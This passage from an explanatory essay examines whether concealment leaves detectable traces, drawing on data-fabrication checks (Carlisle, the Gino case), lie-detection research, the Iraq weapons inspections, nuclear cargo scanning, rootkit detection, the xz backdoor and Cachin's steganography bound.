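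The more successful tests could compare suspect data with genuine results for the same effect. Hartgerink and colleagues recommend always making this comparison, since an effect that looks enormous on one task may be normal on another. However, inspectors have no such baseline when a researcher claims to have discovered something new. A real fabricator, with a career at stake, might also take more care than a volunteer competing for a small prize.

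They also advise against running these tests automatically on large numbers of papers. Fabrication is probably rare, so most alarms could be false, as in the earlier examples of rare targets.

The behavioural scientist Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, used the tests more cautiously, as a reason to look further. Simonsohn identified two cases of suspected fraud in psychology from published means and standard deviations alone. One was the study with the three similar standard deviations. That similarity is weak evidence by itself, because about one honest study in 80 would look as regular. Simonsohn then analysed the raw data and ruled out innocent explanations such as reporting errors and unusual distributions. We can't tell from two successes how often the tests work.

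### Clinical trials with groups that match too well

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients receive the new treatment, so the groups should differ slightly in age, weight and other respects before treatment begins. If each group has 100 patients and their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the gap between the two average ages has a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. Someone inventing the figures may make the averages almost identical, thinking a fair comparison requires it.

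In 2012, the anaesthetist John Carlisle published an analysis of 168 papers by Yoshitaka Fujii, another anaesthetist, and found trial groups that matched too well. Journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers. Three researchers had already questioned Fujii's published data in 2000, but a reviewer thought they were on a "crusade", according to Hartgerink, and no further investigation followed.

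In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, Carlisle (2017) screened 5,087 trials from anaesthetic and general medical journals, looking for groups that were too different as well as too similar. Retraction Watch (2017) counted 95 papers with results that should occur less than once in 10,000 trials. Chance alone should have produced about one at most.

So something other than chance affected most of the 95, but it wasn't necessarily fraud. Pharmaceutical Manufacturer, a trade publication, lists unintentional error, correlation, stratified allocation and poor methodology among the possible causes. Correlation matters because tall patients tend to be heavy, so groups that happen to match in height will probably match in weight too. A method that treats the two matches as separate coincidences exaggerates how unlikely they are.

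Stratified allocation balances the groups on purpose, for example by giving each the same number of older patients. *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (Senn, 2017) opens its discussion of Carlisle's paper with a passage in which the statistician R. A. Fisher recommends designing experiments to eliminate some differences and leaving the rest to chance. A trial that follows this advice will have groups more alike than simple randomisation would produce.

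Small reporting choices can also create large anomalies. In the example with 100 patients per group, two genuine average ages would round to the same whole number about 27% of the time, so a table of rounded figures can show a perfect match even when the exact averages differ. Mislabelling can distort the results more. Papers often report the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average, instead of the standard deviation. Here the standard error would be 1 year and the standard deviation 10. If a paper labels the standard error as the standard deviation, an ordinary gap of 1.4 years between the groups appears almost ten times as large as the typical difference expected by chance.

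Retractions are only a limited check on the method. Retracted trials were more likely to have extreme results, but journals had retracted some of them because of calculations like Carlisle's. Piraino (2017), in *Issues in the statistical detection of data fabrication and data errors*, notes that retractions are rare and that many fabricated findings may remain in print, so a flagged paper that nobody has retracted is not necessarily a false alarm.

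Carlisle later examined trials submitted to a journal, sometimes with access to individual patients' data. He called trials "zombies" if they had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted them. Medical Brief reports that he had expected perhaps one in ten to be zombies and was surprised by how common they were. Yet when he had only summary tables, he judged just 1% of trials to be zombies. The trials with raw data may have been more suspicious to begin with, but raw data would also help expose copying. Inventing patients by copying blocks of real ones produces plausible digits and spread, and the copied rows are visible only in the full spreadsheet.

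Rejecting the zombies did not keep them out of the literature. Most of them had appeared in other journals within about three years.

### A spreadsheet that recorded its own history

Altering a file can leave evidence unrelated to the digits or spread of its numbers. A well-documented example comes from the case of Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor who denies fabricating data.

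The Data Colada researchers took concerns about four of Francesca Gino's studies to Harvard in 2021. Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, concluded that Gino had more likely than not committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" on all five allegations they examined, though they were not unanimous on one allegation.

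Gino sued Harvard and the bloggers. A federal judge dismissed the defamation claims in 2024 (Poets & Quants, 2024), and Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026 the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims then before the court. Chavez (2026) notes in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that this ruling did not determine whether Gino committed research misconduct. Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one claim.

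The spreadsheet came from a 2012 paper on dishonesty, in which 101 people earned money by solving puzzles and then claimed travel expenses on a form. Those who signed at the top reportedly claimed $5.27 on average, compared with $9.62 for those who signed at the bottom. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, noticed that almost all the posted rows were sorted by experimental group and participant number. Eight rows in these two groups were duplicated or out of sequence, and all eight had extreme values that favoured the paper's hypothesis.

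An Excel file contains a hidden list, called calcChain, of the order in which Excel works out the formulas. According to Simonsohn and colleagues, a formula keeps its place in this list when somebody moves its row, so the list can reveal where the row used to be. Participant 7 was in the group that signed at the bottom. But calcChain placed that row between participants 3 and 10 in the control group, which signed nothing, and that is exactly where a participant numbered 7 would belong. Most of the other misplaced rows also seemed to have come from a different group. (One had apparently moved within its own group, which would not have changed the result.)

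In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino replies that calcChain can fall out of order when a user sorts the data or drags a formula down a column, or when Excel reorganises its calculations. By Gino's count, 67 of the 101 rows had at least one entry out of order, and the irregular rows were no more likely than the rest to have one. Gino also thinks the assistants typed in the results from stacks of paper that may have been slightly out of order.

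This is a good objection because it supplies a baseline. If two thirds of the rows are out of order, inspectors can infer almost nothing about a particular row from its being out of order. The objection does less to explain why the earlier positions fitted the participants' numbers, because an accidental reshuffle would seldom produce that fit.

A forensic firm hired by Harvard independently checked the posted data against a file from the research assistant who had helped with the study. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023), in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, report that the firm could match 90 of the 101 rows by participant number and group. All eight participant numbers that the bloggers had flagged were among the 11 it could not match. By chance, fewer than one of the eight would have been among those 11 on average.

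The firm also found unexplained changes in 52% of the responses. If that is right, the misplaced rows correctly pointed to tampering but revealed only a small part of it.

The assistant's file also helps to separate honest error from alteration. Two participant numbers, 13 and 49, each appeared twice in the posted data. The two rows for 13 described people of different ages who studied different subjects, and both rows were already in the assistant's file, so somebody had probably given out the same number twice. The rows for 49 had identical personal details, and only one of them was in the assistant's file. Gino objects that many participants shared the same details and that the bloggers should have treated both pairs alike. The matching details are weak evidence of alteration, but the absence of one row from the assistant's file is much stronger evidence.

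Alterations that all favour the same conclusion are another sign of deliberate change. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) compares two versions of the data from a 2020 study of how morally impure people felt about networking. In the group that the hypothesis expected to feel worse, 88 participants had higher ratings in the posted version than in the version on the survey platform. In the group expected to feel better, 16 had lower ratings. Careless mistakes would not usually all help the hypothesis. The participants' written comments had not been changed to match, so a participant who described the event as "dirty" now appeared to have rated it as not dirty at all.

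Gino has suggested that someone else altered the version on the survey platform. Simmons, whom Gino was suing at the time, answers that this person would have had to turn nonsensical data into sensible data. Gino also argues that Harvard's finding on this study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

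Harvard has since alleged a second act of concealment. In 2023 Gino announced the discovery of an older file that agreed with the published results of the signing experiment. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report by Harvard's forensic expert, who found that Excel had recorded the file's last change in September 2023, while the operating system dated it to July 2010. Saving a file updates both dates and copying it updates only the operating system's, so the operating system's date should never be the earlier one. The expert concluded that somebody had backdated the file by hand. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine and that nobody acting for Gino backdated it. Harvard's counterclaim for defamation, which accuses Gino of supplying a falsified dataset, is still before the court.

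## Do people who hide something give themselves away under questioning?

A suspect in an interview has to keep a false story going while the inspector watches and chooses the next question, whereas people who invent data can finish before anyone inspects it. If concealment leaves traces anywhere, it should leave them under questioning. American courts rely on the idea that it does. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) cites model instructions that tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" when deciding whether to believe the testimony.

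The experiments below compare liars with people telling the truth, not with people who are honestly mistaken, so they can show only whether lying leaves traces.

### Why lying might be hard

One reason to expect signs of lying is that liars may feel guilty and anxious about it. Bond and DePaulo recount a 1969 theory by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who thought liars had to hide these feelings as well as whatever they were lying about. Ekman and Friesen predicted that the feelings would show least in the face, which people are good at controlling, and most in the legs and feet.

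Lying may also take more mental effort. A burglar who claims to have spent the evening at the cinema has to make up the details, avoid contradicting anything the police might know, and remember the story for later interviews, while an honest suspect only has to remember what happened. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) cites brain-imaging research in which areas involved in working memory and inhibition were more active when people lied.

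But honest suspects can be frightened too, and may struggle to remember what they did on an ordinary Tuesday three weeks ago. Bond and DePaulo think that most everyday lies cause the liar little anxiety or guilt, and that a scripted lie can take less effort than a carefully accurate statement. A burglar who went to the cinema the night before the burglary could describe that evening and change only the date.

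### How small the signs are

In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 120 studies that had tested 158 possible signs of lying. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) summarises the results. Most of the signs had little or no connection with lying. Liars did not look away more than honest people, and they did not reliably fidget, blush or stumble over their words. Liars spoke at a higher pitch and had more dilated pupils, and their stories were shorter, less detailed and somewhat less plausible.

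The median difference between liars and honest people was only a tenth of a standard deviation. If a behaviour follows bell curves that close together in the two groups, the best rule based on that behaviour alone would be right about 52% of the time.

People who watch a real speaker can use many signs at once, but this hardly helps them. Bond and DePaulo combined research on 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies, so in the earlier condition t was 0.47 and f was 0.39. In the first worked example, where hiding cut the success of the ordinary check from 70% to 20%, a trace check with that many false alarms would have to catch about 77% of hiders before hiding backfired.

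Hartwig and Bond note that people who judge credibility for a living do no better at it than anyone else. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so innocent defendants may look more deceptive because they want the jury to believe them.

Either people look for the wrong signs or there is not much to see. Surveys suggest the first explanation, since in 51 of 58 countries the belief that people mentioned most often was that liars avoid eye contact. Hartwig and Bond tested the two explanations by breaking accuracy down into three parts, all measured as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

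accuracy = (how well the signs predict lying) × (how predictably judges follow the signs) × (how well the judges' use of the signs matches the best use)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The last number is high, so people rely on roughly the right signs, whatever they say in surveys. Eye contact, for example, had only a weak link with their judgments. But a judge who used the signs perfectly would still reach only 0.36. In the other kinds of judgment that psychologists have studied this way, the signs predict the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80. If the signs of lying were that good, ordinary judges would reach about 0.47 without using them any better.

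Hartwig and Bond inferred the 0.93 from the other numbers. They assumed that the variation in lying that the signs don't explain is unrelated to the variation in people's judgments that the signs don't explain. If the two are related as strongly as is typical in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, but the weakness of the signs is still the biggest limit on accuracy.

Even these weak signs may look stronger than they are. Computer simulations of the research suggest that publication bias, small samples and a shortage of repeat tests may have inflated many of the reported effects so much that nobody can tell whether a given sign is real. For example, if the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations and a laboratory compares 20 liars with 20 honest people, it must observe a difference of about 0.64 or more, in either direction, to reach the usual standard of statistical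 significance. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate from such studies will be at least six times too large or will point the wrong way.

Studies of what liars say, rather than how they behave, depend on someone deciding what counts as a detail or a complication. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) warns that this flexibility can lead to false positives. In a survey of 50 active deception researchers, the only point that more than 80% agreed on was that avoiding eye contact is not generally a sign of lying. About 70% thought that liars give less detail.

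### When the stakes are high

Most of the experiments involved students with little to lose, and the signs might be clearer in someone who fears prison. *Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) therefore studied 78 people who had appealed on television for the return of a missing relative, about half of whom had killed the relative. The researchers coded all 74,731 frames of the footage and found four signs that together distinguished the two groups with about 90% accuracy. The liars tended to raise their eyebrows and smile, and they used fewer words and more tentative ones, such as "maybe".

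*Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (2025), by ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues, tested the signs on new cases. Some appeared again and others did not, and overall they predicted no better than chance, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

This often happens when researchers derive a rule from the same cases they use to judge it. With 78 people and many behaviours to measure, a few behaviours will separate the groups partly by luck, and a formula that combines them will look excellent until someone tests it on new people. Hartwig and Bond had excluded analyses that chose signs because they worked in the sample being analysed. The four signs also came from existing theories of deception, which gave some protection against this problem, but evidently not enough.

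Successful liars, like undetected frauds, are hard to study, because a killer who also fooled the police would either be missing from the sample or count as an honest relative.

### Holding back the evidence

Hartwig and Bond concluded that interviewers would gain more from making liars behave differently than from learning lists of signs. A method called strategic use of evidence tries to do this by controlling what the suspect knows.

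Suppose someone burgled a warehouse on Friday night, and a camera recorded a suspect's van in the next street at ten o'clock. An untrained interviewer might start by showing the suspect the picture. A guilty suspect then knows what to explain and says they stopped there for a phone call, just as an innocent suspect who really had stopped for one would.

An interviewer who uses the evidence strategically starts by listing innocent ways the van could have got there. The suspect then describes Friday evening before hearing about the camera. The interviewer asks questions that test each innocent explanation, such as whether anyone else drove the van or whether the suspect went near that part of town, and mixes them with others so that none stands out. The interviewer shows the picture and asks for an explanation only after the suspect has committed to an account.

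A guilty suspect has a reason to avoid placing the van at the warehouse and may say that it stayed at home all evening, while an innocent suspect has no reason to leave out the phone call. The picture therefore contradicts the guilty suspect's account but not the innocent one's. This difference arises because the interviewer kept quiet about the picture, which is an independent check only as long as the suspect does not know about it.

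An experiment tested the method with 82 police trainees and 82 mock suspects, some of whom lied. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for trainees who had not, little better than the 54% that ordinary people manage. If the two groups were the same size, the scores were 35 and 23 out of 41. With numbers that small, the true benefit of training could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 48 percentage points. Liars also contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them.

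*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones do. They also contradict it more when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually rather than at the start. But the review found signs that smaller studies reported larger effects, which often happens because small studies that find nothing go unpublished. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the effect may be much smaller than the published studies suggest.

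The method works only if the suspect talks and the interviewer has reliable evidence that the suspect does not know about. It also catches lies unrelated to the crime. Someone who parked near the warehouse to visit a lover might also claim to have stayed at home, and the camera footage would contradict that account too.

### Evasive answers

Interviewers can also question a suspect twice and compare the answers. This works less well than it might seem, because liars know that contradictions look bad. Masip and colleagues explain that liars tend to memorise a story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct the event each time and get some details wrong. Several earlier experiments therefore found the two groups about equally consistent.

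Masip and other researchers designed an interview to make repetition harder. In their experiment, 24 people committed a mock crime and another 24 carried out four innocent tasks. The guilty participants had to pretend they had done the tasks, and could prepare by asking the experimenter about them. Everyone then answered 16 questions about the tasks while the interviewer held a stopwatch and warned that slow answers could be a sign of lying. Half the questions were about central details, such as what the first task was, and half were about minor ones, such as how many chairs were in the office. A week later, the participants unexpectedly had to answer the same questions again.

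The guilty participants contradicted themselves more often. They also gave more evasive answers, such as saying "I don't remember" or, when asked which wall a poster was on, saying there was no poster. A statistical rule classified 69% of the participants correctly from their consistency, 87% from their evasive answers and 94% from both combined. The interviewers judged each suspect straight after one of the interviews and were right 54% of the time.

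Masip and colleagues then gave the transcripts to 475 students and 142 Spanish police officers. Some readers used their own judgment, and others counted particular kinds of answer and applied a cut-off score.

| What the readers relied on | Students correct | Police officers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between interviews | 65% | 60% |
| Their own judgment | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
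| Consistency and evasive answers combined | 88% | 93% |

These scores are impressive for people reading a transcript, and they support the view that a good interview matters more than a skilled observer. The readers who received no instructions did far better than the interviewers had, probably because they could compare both sets of answers side by side. But the cut-off scores came from the same 48 suspects the readers judged, and the police officers saw only 12 of them. Given that the signs from the televised appeals failed, it would be unwise to expect 93% on new suspects.

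Evasive answers helped identify guilty participants partly because those participants had never done the tasks in their alibi. When they said "I don't remember", they often had nothing to remember. An innocent person who did the tasks without paying attention could give the same answers and look guilty.

Any technique that makes an interview harder carries a similar risk. Some researchers have suggested asking people to tell their story backwards, because this should be especially hard for liars. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* found that this did not help detect lies when people described their plans. Telling the story backwards raised observers' average rating of truth tellers' mental effort from 3.82 to 4.58 on a seven-point scale.

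### From flight to guilt

When a suspect runs away, courts have to decide what that proves. A prosecutor may ask the jury to infer guilt from flight, and American courts often divide that inference into four steps, following a federal appeals court's decision in United States v. Myers (1977).

The jury must first conclude from the defendant's behaviour that the defendant was fleeing. Somebody who left town the day after a robbery may have bought the train ticket weeks earlier. The jury must then conclude that the defendant fled out of guilt, although plenty of people are afraid of the police. The guilt must also be about the crime charged. A driver who speeds away from a patrol car may have drugs in the boot and know nothing about the burglary the police are investigating. Finally, the jury must infer from the defendant's feelings of guilt that the defendant is legally guilty, although people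 can blame themselves for a death they did not legally cause.

Four plausible steps can make a weak argument. If a jury were 80% sure of each step, given that the earlier ones held, it should be only about 41% sure that the whole chain held. (The defendant might still be guilty if the chain broke, but the jury would need other evidence to think so.)

The US Supreme Court has doubted this inference for more than a century. In Alberty v. United States (1896), it said that innocent people sometimes run because they fear being arrested as the guilty party or do not want to appear as witnesses. In Wong Sun v. United States (1963), it wrote that it had consistently doubted how much flight proves in a criminal trial. But in Illinois v. Wardlow (2000), it allowed headlong flight from the police in a high-crime area to help justify a brief stop, which requires much less evidence than a conviction.

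These doubts arise because the weight of flight as evidence depends on how often innocent suspects would also run. If 60% of guilty suspects would run, flight triples the odds of guilt when 20% of innocent suspects would run too, but raises them by only a fifth when 50% would. A jury rarely knows either the guilty or the innocent rate, and the innocent rate is probably higher where people have reason to distrust the police. The base rate discussed earlier also matters, because most people who avoid the police have not committed the crime under investigation.

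### Iraq and the weapons inspectors

Governments made a similar inference about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War UN inspectors checked whether it had ended its banned weapons programmes. The CIA examined how its analysts had interpreted Iraq's response to the inspections in a secret review, *Misreading Intentions*, dated January 2006. The National Security Archive (2012), a research library, obtained the review.

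According to passages quoted by Time, the inspections were more intrusive than the Iraqi leadership had expected. The leadership panicked, secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, and eliminated the evidence, so it could not later prove that it had disposed of the weapons. Inspectors were also reluctant to take its word because it had long obstructed them, a habit the review calls "cheat and retreat".

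Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 after four years away. By then Saddam Hussein had ordered Iraqi officers to cooperate fully, according to a Pentagon study of captured documents and interviews with former officials, which Dupuis describes in *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove mentions of "nerve agents", and presented it as proof that Iraq was obstructing the inspections. But the study concluded that the Iraqis had been clearing away the last traces of old weapons, and that American intelligence had mistaken this for an attempt to hide current ones.

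The conversation was strong evidence that somebody was removing references to nerve agents, but much weaker evidence that Iraq still had the agents themselves. An officer with nerve gas would want those references out of the files, but so would an officer who had none and worried about what inspectors would make of the old paperwork.

The CIA review found that when Iraq made clumsy but genuine attempts to be more open, analysts took them as confirmation that it could hide evidence of banned programmes.

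Arab News' *Saddam’s Monumental Bluff Led to His Downfall* reports that UN teams carried out 731 inspections in four months without finding banned weapons, and that President George W. Bush insisted this proved Saddam Hussein was hiding them. An empty search cannot support that conclusion, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing in a country that has no weapons as in one that has them. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that Iraq had weapons and thought the inspectors had a 30% chance of finding them if they existed. When the inspectors found nothing, the analyst's confidence should have fallen to about 74%. If the weapons were hidden too well for inspectors to find, it should have stayed at 80%.

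After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found that Iraq's weapons capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". Charles Duelfer, who advised the group for the CIA, told the US Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the Gulf War, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004). But the suspicion had some basis, because the group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended.

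Saddam Hussein had also encouraged the mistake. PBS (2004) reports Duelfer's finding that Saddam wanted the world to believe Iraq had more capability than it did. The Iraq Survey Group thought that fear of Iran was the main reason he valued such weapons, and Dupuis adds that Saddam hoped to deter Israel and potential coup plotters. Iraq was therefore trying to convince the UN that the weapons were gone while letting its enemies think otherwise. Even some senior Iraqi officials thought the country might still have hidden weapons, although none claimed direct knowledge of any.

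The inference from evasion failed at the third of the courts' four steps. Iraq had hidden things and obstructed inspectors, but by 2003 much of what it was concealing was that it had no weapons. The CIA review warns that knowing someone to be an effective deceiver weighs heavily in analysts' later judgments. Iraq could do little to correct those judgments because it had destroyed the proof along with the weapons.

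## Can something be hidden without leaving any trace?

Whaley's rule, that every deception creates the clues needed to detect it, is hard to test on people. When researchers find no sign of lying in a suspect's behaviour, they may have looked at the wrong behaviour. Objects and computer files are better test cases because an engineer can work out what hiding them changes. Mathematicians have also proved a limit on how well any inspector can detect hidden messages.

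### Lead in a shipping container

*Radiation Detection and Dual-Energy X-Ray Imaging for Port Security* describes the two kinds of equipment used to look for nuclear material in cargo entering the United States. Radiation monitors detect the gamma rays and neutrons it emits, and X-ray scanners make an image of the load. A smuggler can defeat a radiation monitor by packing enough lead around the material to absorb its radiation, but lead also blocks X-rays. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010) explains that uranium and plutonium produce a bright patch on the image because they are dense, and that lead shielding makes the patch larger.

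A scanner shows a bomb's worth of uranium whether or not it is shielded, so the patch on the scan is mostly evidence of the uranium itself. A dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, is a clearer case of concealment leaving a trace. A gram of cobalt-60 undergoes about 44 trillion radioactive decays a second, so a dangerous source can be too small to notice on an X-ray. The scanner instead shows the lead, which is there only to hide the source.

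A dense region in a scan helps an inspector only if innocent cargo rarely produces a similar one. Henderson (2019), in *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats*, measured how often it does, using scans of 122,500 containers entering a European port by rail. Henderson simulated how various objects would look in the same scanner, then counted the containers that already held a dense region at least as wide. If none of the containers held real nuclear material, every match is a false alarm.

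| Simulated object | 20-foot containers with a match |
|---|---|
| Small sample of nuclear material (100 cm³), no shielding | 90% |
| Nearly enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction, no shielding | 1.5% |
| The same uranium inside 3 cm of lead | 1.3% |
| Empty lead shell, 3 cm thick | 15% |
| Empty lead shell, 6 cm thick | 0.8% |
| Empty lead shell, 9 cm thick | 0.8% |

Hiding a stronger radioactive source from the radiation monitor takes more lead, which makes the container stand out more on the X-ray. Ports can follow up only a few per cent of containers, so a thin lead shell in a 20-foot container would get lost among ordinary cargo, but a thick one would not. Many of the remaining false alarms came from the container's own frame, which better software could ignore. Henderson tested only simulated threats, and the results might be much worse at a port that handles a lot of dense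 ore.

An X-ray also helps only if inspectors take one and interpret it correctly. In 2002 and 2003, ABC News shipped a 15-pound cylinder of depleted uranium to the United States, packed in lead for the first trip. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Effectiveness of Customs and Border Protection's Procedures to Detect Uranium* (2004) records that customs officers identified both shipments as high-risk but still let them through. The first time, they used an X-ray machine and a radiation detector and decided there was no threat, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *ABC tests U.S. border security by smuggling case of uranium*. Customs replied that its inspectors could tell whether uranium was dangerous without opening the container, but the inspector general found the procedures inadequate.

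Henderson reported that only about 5% of containers entering the United States went through a scanner, many of them through scanners too weak to pick out nuclear material by its density. Officials used intelligence to choose which containers to scan, so the chance that a smuggler's container was scanned may have been higher or lower than one in 20. More recent figures on scanner performance may be hard to get. In 2025 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the border agency had not defined key measures for judging its new vehicle scanners.

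### Files missing from a list

Some malicious programs hide by changing what the computer reports about itself. When a user opens a folder, the operating system lists the files in it, and the malicious program removes its own files before the list appears on the screen. An antivirus scanner that relies on the same list never examines those files.

*Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool built at Microsoft that looks for this kind of tampering. GhostBuster gets a list of files from the operating system in the usual way, then reads the disk's own index directly, bypassing the point where most file-hiding programs interfere. If a file is in the index but missing from the list, something has probably hidden it.

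The tool exposed all ten file-hiding programs the researchers had collected, which used six different hiding techniques. It raised no false alarms on eight ordinary computers because, Wang and colleagues explain, legitimate programs rarely hide files. The more common approach at the time was to compare a computer with an earlier snapshot of itself. That can also catch malicious programs that don't hide, but it raises many false alarms because legitimate software constantly changes files.

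In the terms of the earlier condition, GhostBuster had a t of ten out of ten and an f close to zero. Whether hiding then backfires depends on s₀, the chance that an ordinary scanner would have caught the program if it hadn't hidden. If the scanner already recognises the program, s₀ is close to 1 and the trace check can do little more than cancel out the benefit of hiding. If nobody has seen the program before, s₀ is close to zero, because its visible files would probably go unnoticed among hundreds of thousands of others. Hiding those files would let GhostBuster find the program within minutes. This is the clearest example so far of concealment making a target easier to find, though ten programs is a small sample.

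The researchers also combined the two checks. They infected a computer with a program called Hacker Defender and ran an antivirus scanner that could recognise it. The scanner found nothing because Hacker Defender had hidden its files. When the researchers ran GhostBuster from inside the scanner, it revealed the hidden files. To avoid GhostBuster's comparison, the program would have to leave its files visible, and the scanner would then detect them.

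A programmer who knows about GhostBuster can stop hiding files and rely on nobody recognising them. The Microsoft group acknowledged this in an earlier paper, *Strider GhostBuster* (2004): "The best way to hide is not trying to hide." The programmer can also store the code somewhere that neither list covers, such as the memory of a video card.

### A login that took half a second too long

In early 2024, somebody put a backdoor into xz, compression software used on Linux systems. A backdoor is a hidden way into a program. This one targeted SSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely, and probably let an attacker get in without permission.

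The attacker hid most of the malicious code in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged or compressed files for testing the software. The line that activated the code was only in the packaged release files, so nobody would have found that line by reading the public source code. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) notes that nothing looked wrong in the repository. The code also installed itself only under certain conditions, such as when somebody was building a package for one of the main families of Linux systems.

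Andres Freund, who was not a security researcher, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processing power. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The backdoor caused this delay by searching through tables in the computer's memory for the function it would replace. A tool that checks how programs use memory had also reported errors, which the attacker noticed and tried to eliminate in the next release.

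The delay was arguably a trace of the backdoor more than of its concealment, since the search that caused it was part of how the backdoor worked. But the backdoor had to search for its target partly because the attacker had put the code in a compression library that SSH does not use directly.

Another trace did come from the concealment. The backdoor stayed inactive if it detected certain settings that programmers use to find faults. On Freund's older computer, the SSH program normally took about half a second to display its help text but only about a hundredth of a second with one of those settings on, a difference that an ordinary program would have little reason to show.

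### Independent checks

In all three cases, the hider controlled what one check would show, but another check exposed the hiding. Lead shielding blocks radiation from the source, but it also blocks X-rays, so it shows up on an X-ray scan. A program that removes files from the operating system's list still leaves them on the disk. The xz attacker could make the source code look clean but could not control how long a login took on somebody else's computer.

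Without the other check, the hiding would probably have worked. A well-shielded source would pass a radiation monitor, and a user looking through folders would see an ordinary computer. When Freund reported the problem, about five weeks after the first affected version of xz came out, the affected versions had spread mostly to pre-release versions of Linux. If logins had stayed fast, the backdoor might well have reached the stable versions that companies run on their servers. Somebody could still have found it by comparing the release files with the repository, but nobody is known to have done so in those weeks.

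Adding a second check does not help if it depends on the same source as the first. FU, a program in the GhostBuster study, hid running programs by removing them from the list the operating system uses to report what is running. GhostBuster's usual method compared the operating system's report with that list, and the two matched because FU had altered the list itself. The researchers had to read a different record, which the computer needs for other purposes, to find the hidden programs.

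A malicious program with enough control over the computer could interfere with any reading made while it is running. Wang and colleagues therefore also started the computer from a clean CD, so that the malicious program never ran, and compared the disk with the earlier list. This took longer, and it raised a few false alarms because some files had changed between the two readings. Seven of the eight computers had at most two false alarms, and the other had seven.

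### How well any inspector could do

The clearest limits on detection come from the theory of steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent material such as photographs. Researchers usually explain the problem with two prisoners who want to plan an escape while a warden reads everything they send each other. The warden only needs to detect that a message is hidden, even if he can't decode it, so his task is the same as that of any inspector trying to tell altered items from ordinary ones.

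Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured the difference between ordinary and altered material by its relative entropy:

D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that an ordinary item looks like x, and Q(x) is the probability that an altered item does. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely that appearance is among ordinary items than among altered ones. D, the relative entropy in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, averaged over ordinary items. It is zero if ordinary and altered items are statistically identical, and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

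Suppose that hiding a message in a photograph produces an impossible colour 7% of the time and otherwise leaves no statistical difference. Any photograph without that colour is then 1/0.93 times as likely among ordinary photographs as among altered ones. The relative entropy is log₂(1/0.93), or about 0.1 bits. A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner can act only on the impossible colour, and so misses 93% of the hidden messages.

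Cachin proved that if the relative entropy between the distributions of unaltered and altered items is at most ε bits, an inspector who allows no false alarms will miss an altered item with probability at least 2^−ε, whatever the hiding method. That minimum is about 93% when ε is 0.1, 50% when ε is 1, and about one in a thousand when ε is 10.

The proof relies on the fact that analysing data cannot increase relative entropy. An inspector reaches a verdict by analysing the item, so the relative entropy between the verdicts on ordinary and altered items can't exceed the relative entropy between the items themselves. If there are no false alarms, every ordinary item gets the verdict "clean", and an altered item gets the same verdict with probability β, the miss rate. The relative entropy between the verdicts is therefore log₂(1/β). Since this cannot exceed ε, β must be at least 2^−ε.

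An inspector who accepts some false alarms can catch more. In the notation of the earlier condition, Cachin's general bound is

f log₂(f / t) + (1 − f) log₂[(1 − f) / (1 − t)] ≤ ε.

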